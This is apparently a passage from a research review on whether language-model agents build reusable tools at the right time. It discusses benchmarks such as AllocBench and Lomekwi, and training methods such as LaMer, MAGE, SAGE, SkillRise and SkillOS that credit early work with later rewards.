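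The models' written reasoning changed too. On the second ball of one stream, Opus wrote, "Still gathering information; too early to commit a keep." When the same stream used scripts instead, Opus simply said on the first problem that it would write a script for this type of problem. In another stream, it first mentioned its allowance when it had one script left.

Haiku lost a moderate number of points by committing early. It averaged 37.5 points per stream with balls and 32.7 with unchecked code, while the best choice in hindsight would have earned 49.7.

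Another problem with GPT-5.4-mini was that it built too few scripts. The table doesn't show this because it counts only the commitments a model makes. The model wrote no script in 13 of the 24 streams and averaged about one per stream, although it could write three. When it did build, it usually built at once.

Wang and Xu also tested whether Haiku would respond to charges of up to 24 points per commitment, more than almost any family could earn back. With an allowance of three, Haiku kept 23% of new colours at first sight when keeping was free and 6% at the highest charge. With unchecked code, it claimed 97% of new families at first sight when claims were free and 99% at the highest charge. But even with balls, Haiku kept too many colours. At 24 points per colour, it finished an average of 33 points below zero, although it could have finished at zero by keeping nothing. So with balls, Haiku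 was mainly good at judging when to keep a colour, and much less good at judging whether to keep any at all.

Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, because OpenAI's interface rejected tools when it was on. Reasoning was also off in the problems with balls, so it doesn't explain the change in behaviour, but the models might wait more often with scripts if they could reason first. The problems are also artificial. In real work, agents rarely face a fixed limit on the number of tools, and families of tasks are harder to tell apart.

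### Training a model to wait

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, kept 74% of its colours at first sight. Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning to teach it to wait. The training credited each decision with all the points that followed in the stream, which amounts to a cross-task discount factor of 1. After 20 rounds, the model kept 6% of colours at first sight on streams it hadn't seen. It also waited when coins, arrows or potions replaced the balls.

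The new habit did not carry over to numerical problems. The first-sight share was 62% before training and 69% after in the claims version, and 91% before and 95% after in the version with working scripts. Chance could explain both differences. Credit for later rewards therefore taught the model to wait only in games much like the one it trained on.

Four pilot training runs with GRPO, which gave each stream a single score, made no progress. The successful run used PPO and a second model that had access to the true frequencies and evaluated each decision separately. These results come from one small model and one training recipe, so training on a wider range of tasks may not lead to the same failure to carry over.

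Wang and Xu attribute the models' eagerness to write scripts to training on unrelated coding problems, but they didn't compare models with different training, so this is a conjecture. They also suggest, but have not tested, having one agent decide which families should get a tool and another write the code, because most of the models waited when they only had to make claims.

### When nobody mentions the tool

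AllocBench gives a model the means to write scripts and tells it how many it may write. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a game in which the model has to discover that it can build a machine. The model has to open nine to eleven locked doors. Each time it searches a door, it finds the key to a random door and a fragment of one of two to four types. Combining the right two types makes a machine that produces the key to any door. The instructions list combining objects as a possible action but don't mention a machine. Objects are named with single letters, so the model can't guess what they do from games it read about in training.

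An agent can win without building the machine. With ten doors, searching for all the keys and using them takes about 39 actions on average, and the agent has 47, which gives it roughly an 81% chance of finding every key in time. Building the machine is more reliable, so a good player would build it, but a model that doesn't build it can still do well.

To find where models go wrong, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the probability of success into parts:

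$$S = CRE + G$$

- $S$ is the probability of opening every door.
- $C$, curiosity, is the probability that the agent at some point holds the two fragments it needs.
- $R$, recognition, is the probability that it builds the machine once it holds them.
- $E$, efficiency, is the probability that it opens every door once it has built the machine.
- $G$, for "grind", is the probability that it opens every door without building the machine.

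Because an agent can't build without the parts, $CRE$ is the probability of building and winning. The win rate alone is a poor measure of $R$. Suppose, as a made-up example, that $C$ and $E$ are both 0.9 and the agent wins 80% of the games in which it doesn't build. If $R$ is 0.5, it wins 84.5% of all games. If $R$ drops to 0.2, it still wins 81.8%.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran 180 games with each of ten models. Success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with model size. But Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Haiku, and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights built it less often than the version with 4 billion. The difference came from recognition, as the two larger models more often had the right parts but didn't build the machine.

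This trend is based on few models. The graphs leave out four of the ten models because those four rarely built the machine. They include the smallest Qwen3.5 model and a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights. The machine also helps only within one game, so the test shows whether a model notices a useful tool, not whether it would build one for later tasks.

A second experiment gives exact rates, but the agent has to find a tool rather than build one. It is given a long division problem and 4 to 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool returns the answer and the others return nothing useful. The table shows how often Qwen3.5 models tried the right tool, with and without a hint that one tool solves the problem.

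| Model size | No hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 29% | 42% |
| 4B | 10% | 28% |
| 9B | 5% | 24% |
| 27B | 2% | 60% |

The largest model had little need for the tool. Without the hint, it solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, and in 154 it never tried any tool. Over the same range of sizes, the overall success rate rose from 46% to 88%, so ignoring the tools was reasonable for this model. Qwen3 32B, from an older family, clearly missed a chance to benefit from the tool. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand and found the right tool only 6% of the time, compared with 85% when given the hint.

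### Too early in one study, too seldom in the other

The findings of the two studies, both of which Wang and Xu worked on, seem to conflict. Models build tools too soon in AllocBench and miss opportunities to build them in Lomekwi. This is most likely because the prompts make different actions obvious. AllocBench has a command for writing scripts, and the models use it on the first problem they see. In an early check, Opus could solve 25% to 38% of the AllocBench problems by hand, but it tried this on a new family only once in 24 streams. The Lomekwi prompt instructs the agent to open doors, and Opus often kept searching doors when it already had the parts for a better method. The models don't seem to compare the work of building a tool with the work it would save in either case.

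The two tests differ in many other ways, so they can't settle the question. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) offers a more informative comparison, using newer models, because it changes the prompt and keeps the tasks the same. Its agents solve puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Each of the 25 puzzles appears eight times, with a new grid each time. The agent is penalised for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests, so storing a program that applies the rule would avoid nearly all penalties on later appearances. The instructions state that puzzles recur.

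Lenton and colleagues measured how much an agent saved on familiar puzzles compared with the same agent with its memory wiped each time. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available agent programs. Left to its own judgement, it made no measurable savings in any of them. When asked to store anything useful after every puzzle, it saved 42% in one agent program, while the savings of 18% and 7% in the other two could be due to chance. When told to write, check, store and reuse a program for each puzzle, it saved 62% to 72% in all three.

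So the model could build useful tools and had been told that the puzzles would return, but it did not build them until a prompt described doing so. The software around the model was part of the cause. In prime-agent, one of the agent programs, notes last beyond a session only if the agent marks them as global. The prompt explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked a note as global unless asked. When another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, did write down a rule for every puzzle, prime-agent showed it the relevant rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle reappeared. Some of prime-agent's own skills also failed to load during the tests.

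Other recent models also benefit from stored knowledge when they are told to store it. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed 20 models to save facts and rules while working in 18 simulated applications, with limits on how much they could explore. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74 out of 100 when its records carried over between tasks and 25 when they were erased after each task. However, the models were slow to update their records. After an application changed, none recorded more than 38% of the necessary updates by the end of the first affected task. In the Microsoft study, Mak and colleagues also prompted agents to build tools but saw no clear gain in scores, so even if prompting leads agents to build more tools, the tools may not be worth having.

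### What agents write in the course of ordinary work

In tests not designed to measure investment, agents write many scripts and reuse a minority of them. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a command line and a folder for its files, then set it 105 desktop computer tasks. It saved at least one program or similar file in 89 of the tasks and created 776 in total, of which it reused 192 (24.7%). A file counted as reused if at least two commands ran it within the same task, so a script that failed and that the agent corrected and ran again would count. The figure therefore doesn't show how much work the files saved, or whether any would have helped with another task.

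Agents also rewrite scripts they could have kept. Hu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 wrote a near-duplicate of an earlier script from the same task in 21% of programming tasks in Claude Code and 51% in a simpler agent program, where the duplicates accounted for almost 10% of the cost. Claude Code comes with an instruction not to create files unless they are absolutely necessary, and most of its duplicates were short scripts that it ran without saving. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents worked through chains of related programming tasks. Their reuse of their own earlier functions fell by 8 to 24 points between the second task and the last, even though the instructions listed those functions and the agents still looked at them.

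Writing a script again can be sensible if the old one no longer fits. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, followed 4,786 scripts that agents wrote while playing puzzle games whose layout and goals change from level to level. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level. Agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a change of level. Most of the scripts that other scripts called contained details of one level, such as the size of its board. Yet the three runs with Claude Opus 5 each cleared at least 179 of the 183 levels, and the best run cleared all of them. The score counted moves in the game but not the work of writing code, so the agents had little reason to write fewer scripts.

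In one game, though, a more general script did help. A control reversed direction on the fifth level and switched back on the sixth. All three Opus 5 runs started the fifth level still using the old direction. Two then rewrote their scripts to take the direction as an input, and on the sixth level they tried both values and found the right one within a few moves. The third only corrected the stored value and made the same mistake on the sixth level.

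## Can scoring repeated attempts together reward early investment?

A developer can reward early investment by letting an agent attempt the same task several times and scoring the attempts together. In a maze, for example, the agent might spend its first attempt mapping the walls and run out of time before reaching the exit. If the map lets it succeed on the second and third attempts, it gets a higher total score than an agent that wanders at random each time. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning, because training rewards the agent for learning a new task quickly. The agent's weights stay fixed during the series, so it can carry what it learns to the next attempt only through its memory or its context window.

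Training adds up reward over the whole series of attempts, so the series is what Carlsmith would call the incentivized episode. In papers on the method, "episode" usually means a single attempt.

The idea goes back to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which trained a small neural network to maximise its total reward over all its attempts at a problem. The network's memory lasted from one attempt to the next and was wiped before each new problem. In one test, the network had two attempts to find a target in the same maze. Its successful runs averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, because it usually remembered where the target was, though it occasionally forgot and searched the maze again.

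### LaMer and written reflections

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting point, and stops at the first success. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. It tries again with its reflections and the record of its earlier attempts in its context window.

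An action earns credit for the reward still to come in its own attempt and, at a reduced rate, for rewards from later attempts. The cross-episode discount factor, $\gamma$, sets this reduction, as the cross-task discount factor does for rewards from later tasks. A reflection comes after its attempt ends, so all its credit comes from later attempts.

A made-up example with two attempts shows how $\gamma$ affects the decision to explore. Suppose success earns 1. An agent that goes straight for the goal succeeds half the time on each attempt and learns nothing from failing. An agent that explores succeeds on only 20% of first attempts, but after a failure it succeeds 90% of the time. The expected returns are:

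$$\text{direct: } 0.5 + 0.25\gamma \qquad \text{exploring: } 0.2 + 0.72\gamma$$

Exploring is better if $\gamma$ is above about 0.64.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in several text environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In MineSweeper, it uncovers safe squares on a board with hidden mines, and in WebShop it looks for a product that matches a customer's request. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. LaMer's results use $\gamma = 0.6$.

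| Environment | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

GiGPO did better than PPO, GRPO and another standard training method. No prompting-only method solved more than 13% of the tasks in any of the three environments.

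In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the third, as expected of an agent that invests early. However, the GiGPO agent in the table couldn't see its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, it solved 47.9% of tasks in Sokoban, 60.4% in MineSweeper and 74.0% in WebShop within three attempts. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 percentage points, so most of its advantage came from training rather than from memory alone.

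LaMer did best when its memory held only its reflections on earlier attempts. It solved 80.5% of MineSweeper tasks this way, compared with 74.4% when it also had the full record of those attempts and 69.5% when it had only the record. Reflections alone also did best in the other two environments, though in Sokoban they beat keeping both by only half a percentage point.

A higher discount factor did not always help. Of the values Jiang and colleagues tried, 0.6 gave the best results within three attempts in Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 gave the best results in MineSweeper. They suggest that MineSweeper benefits more from giving weight to later rewards because it requires more strategic exploration.

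LaMer's lead over GiGPO may not hold everywhere. Lu and colleagues, who developed SkillRise, reran both methods and found a similar lead in WebShop, where LaMer solved 94.5% of tasks within three attempts and GiGPO solved 80.5%. But in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, LaMer solved 46.8% and GiGPO 55.5%.

### When training punishes the first investment

An agent trained on its total reward over a series of attempts can still fail to learn to invest. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) demonstrates this with a game of 100 pulls on a set of levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other levers average zero as a group, but the best of them gives more than 0.5, so a good player tries them out and then sticks with the best one. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first lever, for a total reward of 50. When the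 first lever gave nothing, so that trying the others sacrificed no reward on average, RL² learned to explore well.

Early in training, the agent can't yet make good use of what it finds, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then makes exploring rarer, and the agent never gets the practice it needs to benefit from exploring. The same could happen with tools. An agent that can't yet reliably find or call its stored functions would lose reward by writing them, even if the whole series were scored together, and might stop writing them before it learned to use them.

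Norman and Clune avoided the problem by training separate policies, one to explore and one to exploit. They rewarded the exploring policy only for how well the exploiting policy did afterwards. Together, the two averaged 127.7 points in the lever game, compared with 56.1 for RL². Stadie, Yang and colleagues had earlier addressed the problem by setting the rewards from exploratory attempts to zero during training, so the agent lost nothing by doing badly in them (*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this also leaves fewer rewards to learn from.

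### MAGE and rewards for improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward each attempt by how much its score improves on the one before. The first attempt counts as an improvement on zero. With three attempts scoring $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, the improvements add up to the last score:

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

Suppose one agent explores and scores 1, 4 and 9, while a cautious agent scores 6, 6 and 7.

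| Agent | Scores | Sum of scores | Improvements | Sum of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 1, 4, 9 | 14 | 1, 3, 5 | 9 |
| Cautious | 6, 6, 7 | 19 | 6, 0, 1 | 7 |

Summing the scores favours the cautious agent, while summing the improvements favours the one that explores. The exploring agent's poor first score does not reduce its total improvement, because a lower start leaves more room to improve.

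This holds exactly only without discounting, and Yang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 between attempts in training. The first score then counts in full as the first improvement, but only 60% of it is subtracted in the second, so it keeps a weight of 0.4. In the example, the discounted improvements total 4.6 for the exploring agent and 6.36 for the cautious one, so the cautious agent now scores higher. MAGE as trained therefore still penalizes a poor first attempt, though less than LaMer does.

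Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with three attempts per series. Besides single-player tasks, they used two games in which the agent faces an opponent with a fixed strategy and has to work out its weaknesses from one game to the next. The table gives percentage success rates at the end of a series, which in some tests was longer than in training.

| Environment | MAGE | LaMer | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
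| Tic-tac-toe | 67.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 91.4 | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| Sokoban | 77.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| WebShop | 100.0 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

In Sokoban, MAGE started at 40.6% and gained almost 37 points over the series. In WebShop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt.

The WebShop result is weaker evidence for rewarding improvement than it looks. When Yang and colleagues rewarded LaMer's summed scores instead of improvement, success in WebShop rose by less than one point over the series of attempts, and they concluded that summed scores can be brittle. But LaMer gained 21 points between the first and third attempts in Jiang and colleagues' original study, and 20 in Lu and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues had the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues did not, so LaMer's poor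 result may reflect that setup more than a general flaw in summing scores. In ALFWorld, where summed scores worked well, MAGE's lead was only 1.6 points.

### Notes that fit only one task

LaMer and MAGE are relevant to tool making because they show that training can credit an agent for work that helps only after the current attempt ends. But the later attempts in a series are usually at the same task, so what the agent carries forward doesn't have to be general. If an agent had three attempts at one sales file, a note that rows 40 to 60 have the day and month reversed would help as much as a function that detects reversed dates in any file. The note would be quicker to write, but it wouldn't help with a different branch's sales file.

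LaMer also stops at the first success. An agent that cleans the file with an excellent function gets no further attempt in which to reuse it, so LaMer rewards learning from failure but gives no credit for reusable work from a successful attempt.

MAGE's undiscounted objective is also less suited to a series of different tasks than to retries of the same one. Someone retrying a task may care only about the final result, but a company with eleven sales files wants all of them clean. If only the last file counted, the agent would have no reason to clean the first ten properly, and a function that saved work on all eleven would get credit for only one use. For different tasks, the sum of the scores is closer to what the user wants, even if it is harder to learn from.

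The habit of learning from earlier attempts does seem to transfer to new tasks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and rewarded it for the number of successes in three attempts. They then tested it on two other games. On the third attempt, it solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% for a model trained on single attempts at the same five games. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the rates were 59% and 21%. On two kinds of household task that Jiang and colleagues had left out of training, LaMer succeeded 81% and 50% of the time, compared with 58% and 36% for ordinary training. Still, the models started each new maze or household task with empty notes.

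Recognizing what different tasks have in common is a further skill. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests it with games such as guessing a number from 1 to 1,000 when the answer is always either 137 or 793. An agent that notices the pattern can stop searching the whole range. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to look for such patterns, or noticed them but didn't use them reliably. Training on repeated attempts may not fix this, since LaMer showed no sustained gain when Lu and colleagues gave it longer chains of different household tasks.

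### Longer runs and noisier credit

Attempts in a series have to run one after another because each depends on the last. LaMer and its baselines used the same number of attempts per training update. Ordinary training could run those attempts all at once, however, and LaMer took about twice as long.

The text the agent must read also grows with each attempt. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because their models' context window held only about 32,000 tokens, and any series that exceeded it scored zero. Dropping old material can help. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for information, and found that keeping only the most recent attempt also worked well.

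Scoring attempts together makes credit noisier because an early action's reward then depends on more events that the action didn't influence. If the scores of three attempts vary independently and by the same amount, adding them triples the variance of the first attempt's credit. With a discount factor of 0.6, the variance rises by only about half (1 + 0.36 + 0.13 = 1.49). This may be one reason higher discount factors did not always help LaMer.

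Lin and colleagues' version of GRPO also gives every token in a series the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages a useful discovery in the first attempt and a careless move in the third together. Xiao and colleagues partly separate the attempts by comparing each one with attempts at the same position in other series, and by crediting it with its own result and those of later attempts. The first attempt's credit still includes any luck in later attempts.

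A developer also has to choose how many attempts to score together, and the choice affects how the agent behaves in use. An agent trained to do well by the third attempt may be a poor choice for a user who allows only one, as LaMer's lower first-attempt scores in MineSweeper and WebShop suggest. Allowing more attempts than in training doesn't necessarily help. Duan and colleagues' maze network, trained on two attempts, took 39 steps on its second attempt but 43 to 44 on its third, fourth and fifth.

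## Can an agent be rewarded for how its skills help later tasks?

Training can reward a skill for being useful later if the agent does several different but related tasks in a row, and the work that produced the skill gets some of the credit for later successes. Unlike retries of a single task, such a sequence favours skills that are at least somewhat general.

### A bonus when the next task uses the skill

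SAGE, Wang and colleagues' training method, uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. AppWorld's 750 tasks are grouped into scenarios of three, and the tasks in each scenario have very similar instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the agent has to text every member of a group who has no account on Venmo, a payment app. The group is the user's parents and siblings in one task, and siblings and roommates in another.

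Each training run is a chain of two tasks from the same scenario. The agent starts the first task with an empty library. At most steps it defines a function and immediately calls it, as DynaSaur does, and the software saves the functions that run without errors. The agent starts the second task with those functions in its context window. In the texting scenario, a trained agent spent 14 turns on the first task, looking up documentation and writing five functions. It finished the second task in five turns by calling each function once.

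Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores on the two tasks, from 0 to 1. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 if the task succeeds completely and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be 1 if the agent uses a function from the first task in the second. The rewards are:

$$R_1 = r_1 + s_1 s_2 u, \qquad R_2 = r_2 + s_2 u$$

If both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first, each task earns a reward of 2. The table shows the rewards for other outcomes.

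| Chain | Reward for first task | Reward for second task |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, with reuse | 2 | 2 |
| Both succeed, without reuse | 1 | 1 |
| First succeeds, second reuses a function but scores 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| First scores 0.8, second succeeds with one of its functions | 0.8 | 2 |

The bonus in $R_1$ is cross-task credit. It depends on what happens in the second task, but training applies it to what the agent wrote in the first. The bonus in $R_2$ rewards the agent only for using its library in the current task.

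SAGE runs each chain eight times and, like GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, separately for the first and second tasks. Suppose all eight runs solve both tasks, and four of them reuse a function. Task scores alone would give every run an advantage of zero. With the bonuses, the average reward is 1.5 for each task, so the runs that reuse a function have an advantage of 0.5 and the others have −0.5. SAGE can therefore encourage an agent to write functions even when it would succeed just as often without them.

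### What the library added and what training added

Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 168 tasks, three in each of 56 new scenarios. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, the percentage of scenarios with all three tasks solved, and the average number of steps per task.

| Training and test | Single tasks | Whole scenarios | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 |
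| GRPO after demonstrations, no library | 66.1 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| SAGE with outcome-only reward | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
| SAGE with a bonus for two successes | 67.9 | 56.6 | 15.7 |
| SAGE, library emptied for the test | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |
| SAGE | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |

SAGE's lead over ordinary GRPO, 60.7% against 51.8%, reflects every difference between the two methods, including the 1,129 Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstrations on which Wang and colleagues first trained SAGE's model. After training on the demonstrations alone, the model completed 41.7% of whole scenarios. GRPO from that same starting point, without a library, reached 51.2%, so the demonstrations alone don't explain SAGE's lead. But SAGE did depend on a good starting point. It reached only 25.6% from the original model, and 55.3% when a round of ordinary reinforcement learning replaced the demonstrations.

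Emptying the trained agent's library isolates what the stored functions contribute during the test. Without them, the agent solved about one fewer of the 168 tasks but completed about three fewer of the 56 scenarios. The library therefore had little effect on the number of tasks solved but concentrated the successes within the same scenarios, probably because tasks that share functions tend to succeed or fail together. It also cut average steps and tokens by 24%. These averages include the first task of each scenario, when the agent has no stored functions to use, so the saving accounts for the work of writing them.

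Even with its library emptied, the SAGE agent's success rate on single tasks was 5 points higher than that of the GRPO agent given the same demonstrations. Most of SAGE's gain on single tasks therefore came from changes to the model during training, and very little came from functions carried over from one test task to the next.

The outcome-only version keeps the chains and the library but scores each task only on its own outcome, with $R_1 = r_1$ and $R_2 = r_2$. Adding the bonuses raised success on whole scenarios by 5.3 points. Because both bonuses were added at once, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the agent for writing a useful function and how much from rewarding it for using one.

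In another version, both tasks earned a one-point bonus whenever both succeeded, with or without reuse, so the first task still got credit for the second. Agents trained this way scored only about one point higher than those trained with the outcome-only reward on whole scenarios, and slightly lower on single tasks. They also used their skills less. Wang and colleagues suggest that most successful chains early in training contained no reuse, so the bonus reinforced working without the library. Rewarding earlier tasks for later success may therefore do little to encourage tool building until the agent is already reusing its tools.

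Each of these figures is an average of three tests of a single trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Wang and colleagues repeated the training. Some of the smaller gaps could disappear if they did.

### Separate credit for solving and writing

In SkillRise, published by Lu and colleagues in July 2026, the agent writes its skills after each task instead of during it. The agent works through three related tasks, roughly from easy to hard. After each of the first two, it reads the record and result of its attempt and rewrites a document of advice. Only this document carries over to the next task. Its instructions are to replace the names of particular objects with general terms and to turn any failure into a warning.

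Because solving and writing are separate steps, training can credit them with different results:

$$G_i^{\text{solve}} = r_i, \qquad G_i^{\text{write}} = \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks and $\gamma$ is the cross-task discount factor, which Lu and colleagues set to 0.6. Suppose the agent fails the first task and succeeds in the next two. Its work on the first task earns 0, but the document it wrote afterwards earns 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96. Training can discourage the failed attempt while encouraging the agent to write down what went wrong. SAGE can't do this, because it gives the first task's bonus only if the agent succeeds at that task.

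A drawback of the separation is that the agent gets no credit, while solving a task, for learning things that would help only later. For example, after cleaning one branch's sales file, it has no reason to try a second method that might suit the next branch's file better.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, and compared SkillRise with LaMer and with GiGPO, which scores tasks separately. Each method used the same number of attempts per training update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

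| Test | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | SkillRise, first attempt | LaMer, three attempts | SkillRise, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 76.7 | 85.9 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| WebShop | 77.3 | 74.2 | 84.4 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| ScienceWorld | 46.1 | 41.4 | 54.6 | 46.8 | 61.0 |

SkillRise seems to start its first attempts with an empty document, so its lead there can't come from reusing stored advice. Lu and colleagues think that training on related tasks together helped the model learn common routines in its weights. For later attempts, SkillRise kept its document and tried the same task again. LaMer is trained specifically for such retries, but SkillRise did at least as well. With 128 test tasks per environment, SkillRise's lead amounts to one task on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, but it is much larger on ScienceWorld.

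Another test checks more directly whether advice carries over between different tasks. Lu and colleagues divided the ALFWorld tasks into sequences of two, four or six and allowed one attempt at each task. SkillRise solved 83.6% in sequences of two and 87.5% in sequences of six, while LaMer, GiGPO and GRPO showed no sustained improvement. Some gain is expected if advice carries over, because a longer sequence gives the agent more chances to refine its document, but this gain is only five tasks out of 128 and could be due to chance.

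None of this isolates the effect of crediting the writing step with later results. Lu and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which all ended training within about one point of each other. They did not try 0, the only value that gives the writing step no credit. With that setting, the agent would still write documents, but training would not teach it to write better ones. A version without documents ended training about three points lower. That gap measures how much the documents help, but an agent might write documents nearly as useful without being credited for later results.

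### Training a curator for a fixed solver

SkillOS (Ouyang et al., May 2026) uses two models, which makes it easier to tell where the gains come from. A solver attempts the tasks, and its weights never change. After each task, a curator reads the record and adds, revises or deletes skills, which are text files of instructions. Reinforcement learning trains only the curator.

In the main experiments, the curator practises on groups of ten related tasks and starts each group with an empty library. Its reward has four parts:

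$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{calls}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{short}}$$

- $r_{\text{task}}$ is the solver's average success on every task after the first.
- $r_{\text{calls}}$ is the share of the curator's commands that are valid and run correctly.
- $r_{\text{quality}}$ is another model's judgement of whether the skills are general, usable and faithful to what happened.
- $r_{\text{short}}$ is higher when the library is short compared with the material the curator read.

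Suppose the solver succeeds on six of the nine later tasks, all the commands are valid, and the last two parts score 0.8 and 0.7 before weighting. The reward is 0.667 + 1 + 0.08 + 0.035, or about 1.78. Valid commands add the most to this total, but GRPO compares runs with each other, so that part cancels out once every run contains only valid commands. Most of the remaining differences in reward then come from success on the later tasks.

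SkillOS tested Qwen3-8B as both solver and curator on ALFWorld. The solver alone solved 47.9% of tasks. Adding a library managed by an untrained curator raised this to 53.1%, and training the curator raised it to 61.2%. The solver never changed, so its improvement must have come through the library. Results varied noticeably between test runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points for the trained curator.

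Ouyang and colleagues then removed parts of the training. Success fell to 60.0% without the reward for short libraries, to 58.6% without the judgement of quality, and to 57.3% when the groups contained random tasks instead of related ones. A curator learns more about what makes a skill useful if the later tasks can use it, but training on random groups still gave about half the benefit. The comparison included no version without $r_{\text{task}}$, so the exact contribution of later success remains unknown here too.

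As training progressed, the curator added fewer new skills and revised existing ones more often. Its early revisions tended to add general tips, while later ones added instructions for handling failed steps.

A stronger model was not always a better curator. When Gemini 2.5 Pro managed the small solver's library without curator training, the success rate was 50.7%, compared with 53.1% when the untrained Qwen3-8B managed it. When Gemini was also the solver, the rate was 79.3%, close to the 80.2% it reached with the trained 8-billion-weight curator. Gemini may have written skills that it could follow but the smaller model could not.

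In *EASE*, Xiong and Tan (2026) found further evidence that a skill has to suit the model that uses it. They trained a SkillOS curator separately for each of three solvers, and each curator worked best with the solver it was trained with. The curator trained with Qwen3-8B raised the success of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 51.9% to 59.6% on ALFWorld, but the larger model's own curator raised it to 69.6%. The larger model's curator hardly helped Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld and lowered its score on ScienceWorld from 24.9 to 22.1. Their own method, EASE, gives one curator a running summary of how the current solver behaves, such as how often it attempts invalid actions. This curator had the best average score with all three solvers and with three newer models that were not used in its training.

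### Finding the edit that helped

SkillOS gives every edit in a run of ten tasks the same advantage. If the solver does well, training reinforces both a helpful skill from the first task and a skill the solver never used. It even reinforces edits made after the tenth task, when no tasks remain to benefit from them.

EASE keeps the same four kinds of reward but trains only on edits that pass two checks. First, the edit must affect a skill that the system retrieves for a later task, or would have retrieved without the edit. Second, on at least one such task, the solver's actions must differ enough from what it usually does without skills. In Xiong and Tan's tests on ALFWorld, removing both checks lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the solver. Training on the same number of random edits did no better than training on all of them, so the benefit came from choosing the right edits.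 But a change in the solver's actions need not be an improvement, and another skill may have caused it.

A more direct method is to try the same task with and without the edit. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Piao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system called Skill-α. A small model reads documents or records of earlier attempts and proposes a change to a skill. A separate model, GPT-4o, then answers a related question once with the old skill and once with the new one. The small model gets a reward of 1 if the answer with the new skill scores higher, and 0 otherwise. It can also leave the skill alone, which gets a reward of 1 if none of the other proposals helps.

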